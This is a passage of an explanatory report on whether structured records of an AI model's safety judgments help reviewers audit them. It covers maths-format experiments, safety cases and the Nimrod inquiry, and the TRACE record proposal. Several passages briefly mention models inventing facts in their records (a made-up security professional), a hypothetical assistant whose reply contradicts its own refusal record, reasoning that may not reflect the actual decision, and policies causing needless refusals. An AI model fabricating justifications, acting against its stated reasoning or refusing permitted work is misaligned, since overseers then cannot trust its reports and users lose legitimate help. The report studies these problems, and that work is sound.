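People found the labelled version more useful and easier to use, and both differences were statistically significant. They were also less accurate with it, but that difference was not significant. The published figures imply that 13 of the 37 people with labelled steps recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. That gap could be chance, but it hardly suggests that the labels helped. Schröppel thinks the length of the labelled solutions, which were about three times as long, may have cancelled out their benefits.

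Preferences were a poor guide in the experiment by Lim and colleagues too. Asked to compare the formats, 14 of the 50 people chose the plan as the most reliable, more than chose any other, and 16 said it gave them the most confidence in a decision. Yet people located only 57% of the errors planted in it. This is some evidence that people trust neatly structured formats more than they should. But when they rated how far they would rely on each format, plain steps scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, ahead of the plan at 3.88. In Schröppel's experiment, trust hardly differed between the two groups.

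The three studies may have reached different results because their layouts changed different things. Zhou and colleagues produced all four of their layouts from a single version of each solution, so the newer layouts mainly made the same steps easier to trace back to the problem. The other two studies had a model write its reasoning differently for each format, and in Schröppel's case at much greater length. A reviewer may therefore benefit from seeing the son's message beside the record about his mother's sleeping medicine, with the words that support each entry highlighted, while extra headings and longer entries may not help. No experiment has yet separated these effects.

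Safety records can also have missing entries, a kind of error that these studies barely tested. Unlike a wrong sum, an omission leaves nothing on the page for a careful reader to correct. For example, SafetyAnalyst left the danger of honey to babies out of its list of harms. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps, but found no significant difference between layouts for that or any other single type of error.

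### Using an argument form instead of reading one

In those experiments, people read a form that a model had already completed. Teachers have tested a more demanding approach, in which people learn the form and use it themselves.

Nussbaum and Edwards (2011), in *Critical Questions and Argument Stratagems*, taught critical questions to seventh-grade pupils discussing current issues, and reported that the pupils became better at bringing the two sides together in their own arguments. Song and Ferretti (2013), in *Teaching Critical Questions About Argumentation Through the Revising Process*, tested templates more directly. They compared college students who learned argumentation schemes and their critical questions with students who learned only the schemes and students who learned neither. The first group wrote better essays than the other two, with more counterarguments and rebuttals. So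 the benefit came from asking the questions, and knowing the form of the argument was not enough.

Extended practice at argument mapping, in which people diagram which claims support which, has produced large gains in reasoning. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) found that undergraduates who took a semester-long seminar on it improved on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been keener to begin with. They also got months of practice and feedback, which a company is unlikely to give the people who review its chatbot's refusals.

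A structured method doesn't always improve professionals' judgments. Intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, marks which evidence conflicts with which explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a task with a known answer. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The study found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias, and the technique may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

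Writing a richer essay and finding a mistake are different skills, so the classroom results don't contradict the result with analysts. They do suggest that a reviewer could answer the template's critical questions from the user's message alone, before opening the model's record, and then compare those answers with the ones in the record. Someone who has already asked whether a doctor approved the hidden medicine is more likely to notice that the record never mentions a doctor. This would take longer than just reading the record, and none of these experiments tested it.

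### What happened to safety cases

Engineers have decades of experience with written arguments that a dangerous system is safe enough to use. In aviation, rail and nuclear power they call such an argument a safety case, which is a kind of assurance case. A safety case covers a whole system rather than one decision, but like a record, it puts an argument into a standard form so that somebody else can check it.

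The most widely used form is goal structuring notation, which *ACCESS* (2024) describes as a way to break a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The claims are called goals, a strategy explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. For a chat assistant, the top goal might be "The assistant does not help users drug people without their consent." The strategy might be to split this into two goals, one for requests in a single message and one for requests spread over a conversation. Test results could support the first. If nobody has tested the second, the diagram marks it as undeveloped, and a reader can see the gap at once.

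Safety engineers also use argument templates, which *PLACIDUS* (2024) describes as predefined ways to break a goal into subgoals, meant to make sound arguments easier to write. The argument is deductive only if the goal is always true when its subgoals are. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) notes that the notation for safety arguments had no special element for a rebuttal, so the project attached a context note to the evidence instead. A template with its own objection field is better for recording objections.

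The best-known safety case failure involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls that the manufacturer wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

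The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the report says that the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" and that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The inquiry therefore blamed how people had used the method and did not reject the method itself.

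Several of the faults that Haddon-Cave lists could easily recur in records of safety judgments:

- Safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. SafetyAnalyst's trees, with their hundreds of effects, invite the same problem.
- They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. A model that has already chosen a verdict can fill in a template in the same spirit.
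- Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, and seldom whether the argument was any good. A script that confirms that every field is full and that the reply matches the verdict does no more than this.

Haddon-Cave also warns about the diagrams. He has seen some that were yards long, and he cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly on the "illusion of pictures", in which a colourful, hyperlinked chart gives both its makers and its readers too much confidence. The maths experiments hint at the same danger, though this warning comes from an engineer's experience rather than a controlled test.

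### How good is the evidence for the method?

Few controlled tests exist in this area. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts whether translating safety arguments into formal logic improves them or justifies the cost, and notes that fewer people might be able to read them. Templates have a similar trade-off, since a template field that suits software may put off the doctor or lawyer whose judgment the developer needs.

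In a review for NASA, Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway examined methods for calculating how confident one should be in a safety argument. Proponents usually support these methods with an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and rarely with an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway found other cases in which the answers were implausible, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. A developer should be equally wary of a calculated harm score, since changing one rating in the earlier padlock calculation reversed the verdict.

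One good reply from defenders of safety cases is that the alternatives also lack evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software work, even though industries such as aviation have a good safety record. It would be unfair to demand proof that safety cases work while accepting ordinary standards on trust. It is more useful to compare a safety case with what a company would otherwise do, which for an AI developer may be to keep an unstructured log that nobody reads.

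The other reply is that a written argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* notes that most standards specify only the evidence to produce, while an assurance case must also include this explanation. For example, a company may test an assistant on 10,000 requests without anyone asking whether they resemble the ones its users send. An explicit argument has to include the assumption that they do, or leave a gap where a critic would expect it.

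Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. These recommendations fit the maths experiments, in which longer and more elaborate formats did not help. But they come from one judge's inquiry into one disaster, and nobody has shown by experiment that shorter safety cases prevent accidents.

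### What should a stored record contain?

The most detailed proposal for a record of AI reasoning is Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which doesn't fly the plane but lets investigators find out what went wrong. Its main fields cover:

- the claim and its type, such as a fact, a prediction or a recommendation;
- the premises, and the unstated rules that connect them to the claim;
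- the evidence, with its source and how credible that source is;
- the objections, and which of them still stand;
- the tests that the claim failed, the evidence that is missing, and a suggested repair;
- the verdict, which can be accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject.

The record also marks whether each part of the argument comes from the original text, an answer to a question, or the evaluator's own reconstruction. With these labels, reviewers would have seen that some models invented a security professional as the sender of a request for stolen card details, as long as the models labeled the invention honestly.

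Chang and Chang add a rule that an agent can't do anything lasting, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, until a record with a verdict exists. The software that reads the record must treat a missing or incomplete one as a reason not to act. An "accept" verdict means only that the claim has enough support, and doesn't authorise the action. A separate policy or a person decides whether that support is enough for what is at stake. Corrections are added as new versions, so the old mistake stays visible.

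In the paper's main example, a rescue team wants to send a boat through a flooded channel to reach four stranded residents. A prediction program gives the plan a 92% chance of success but reports that conditions are far outside those it was built for. The record therefore marks the decision as deferred and lists the missing evidence, a current view of the channel. A drone then finds debris in the way. A new version of the record marks the route as rejected, and another record supports a longer one.

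The same procedure would suit the care-home nurse who asks how to mix a resident's medicine into food. In the first version of the record, the assistant would list the doctor's approval as missing, defer its verdict and propose checking the care plan. If it found the approval there, it would cite it in a second version and conclude that it could answer. An auditor could later see that the assistant had checked for approval before answering.

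The paper reports no performance results. Its flood example is invented, and Chang and Chang leave the experiments to future work, but they specify results that would count against their proposal. For example, the eight stages of their procedure are unnecessary if a single model call can write equally good records at a similar cost. The records also serve only as an archive if an agent that must consult them makes no fewer mistakes than an identical agent that doesn't.

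The automatic checks test whether the record's fields agree with one another, not whether they are true. *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, by McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, makes the related point that labelling something as evidence does not make it special. The developer should therefore store the original request, the results of any lookups and the model's working text along with the record. The developer should also store the versions of the model and the safety policy, because nobody can repeat the decision without them.

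### Sorting errors by field

A record with separate fields can also help a developer decide what to fix. AuditPlan's labels already separate a missed threat from a false alarm, and a fuller record would allow finer distinctions. Suppose that five assistants all mishandle requests about hidden medicine, and that reviewers trace each mistake to a different field:

| Field at fault | What the reviewer finds | Likely repair |
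|---|---|---|
| Facts | The record claims a doctor's approval that appears nowhere in the conversation. | Require an exact quotation or a link to the source. |
| Rule | The record correctly applies a policy that bans all questions about medicine in food. | Rewrite the policy. |
| Expected harm | The facts are right, but the record rates an overdose as unlikely. | Add training examples about sedatives. |
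| Missing evidence | The care plan was available and the assistant never opened it. | Add a lookup before the verdict. |
| Verdict | Every field points to refusal, and the assistant states a dose. | Block replies that contradict the record, and investigate the cause. |

If the developer only counted wrong decisions, they would see five identical failures and might retrain all five assistants to refuse more often. That could hide the faults in the first, third and fifth assistants. It would make the second worse if the policy was already causing needless refusals, and the fourth would turn away nurses who had a doctor's approval.

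Sorting errors by field works only if reviewers agree about which field is at fault. Trained annotators often disagreed about which scheme an argument used, and reviewers can easily mistake a false fact for a bad harm assessment when the first led to the second. Chang and Chang also warn that people can blame every wrong verdict on a mistake in an earlier field, so the method never seems to fail. And if the written reasons didn't cause the decision, correcting the faulty field may change what the assistant writes in the next record without changing what it does, so the developer has to test the correction on new requests.

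### Which conditions of auditability does this support?

For a record to be auditable, a reviewer must be able to read it, check it against the facts and compare it with other records, and the reasons it gives must have influenced the decision. The experiments best support the claim that a fixed form helps with checking, but only for layouts that keep the source beside the reasoning. A form that only adds labels or a plan may not help people find errors, and may make them worse at it.

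The evidence on readability is mixed. Schröppel's participants found labelled steps easier to use, but Lim and colleagues' participants rated the template the hardest format to understand, at 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.12 for plain steps. The argument that a template makes comparison easier is based on the design of its fields. Software can sort them, and the repair table shows what a developer could do with the result. However, none of these studies measured whether reviewers find more faults that way.

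None of this evidence bears on whether the reasons influenced the decision, which nobody can learn just by reading a record.
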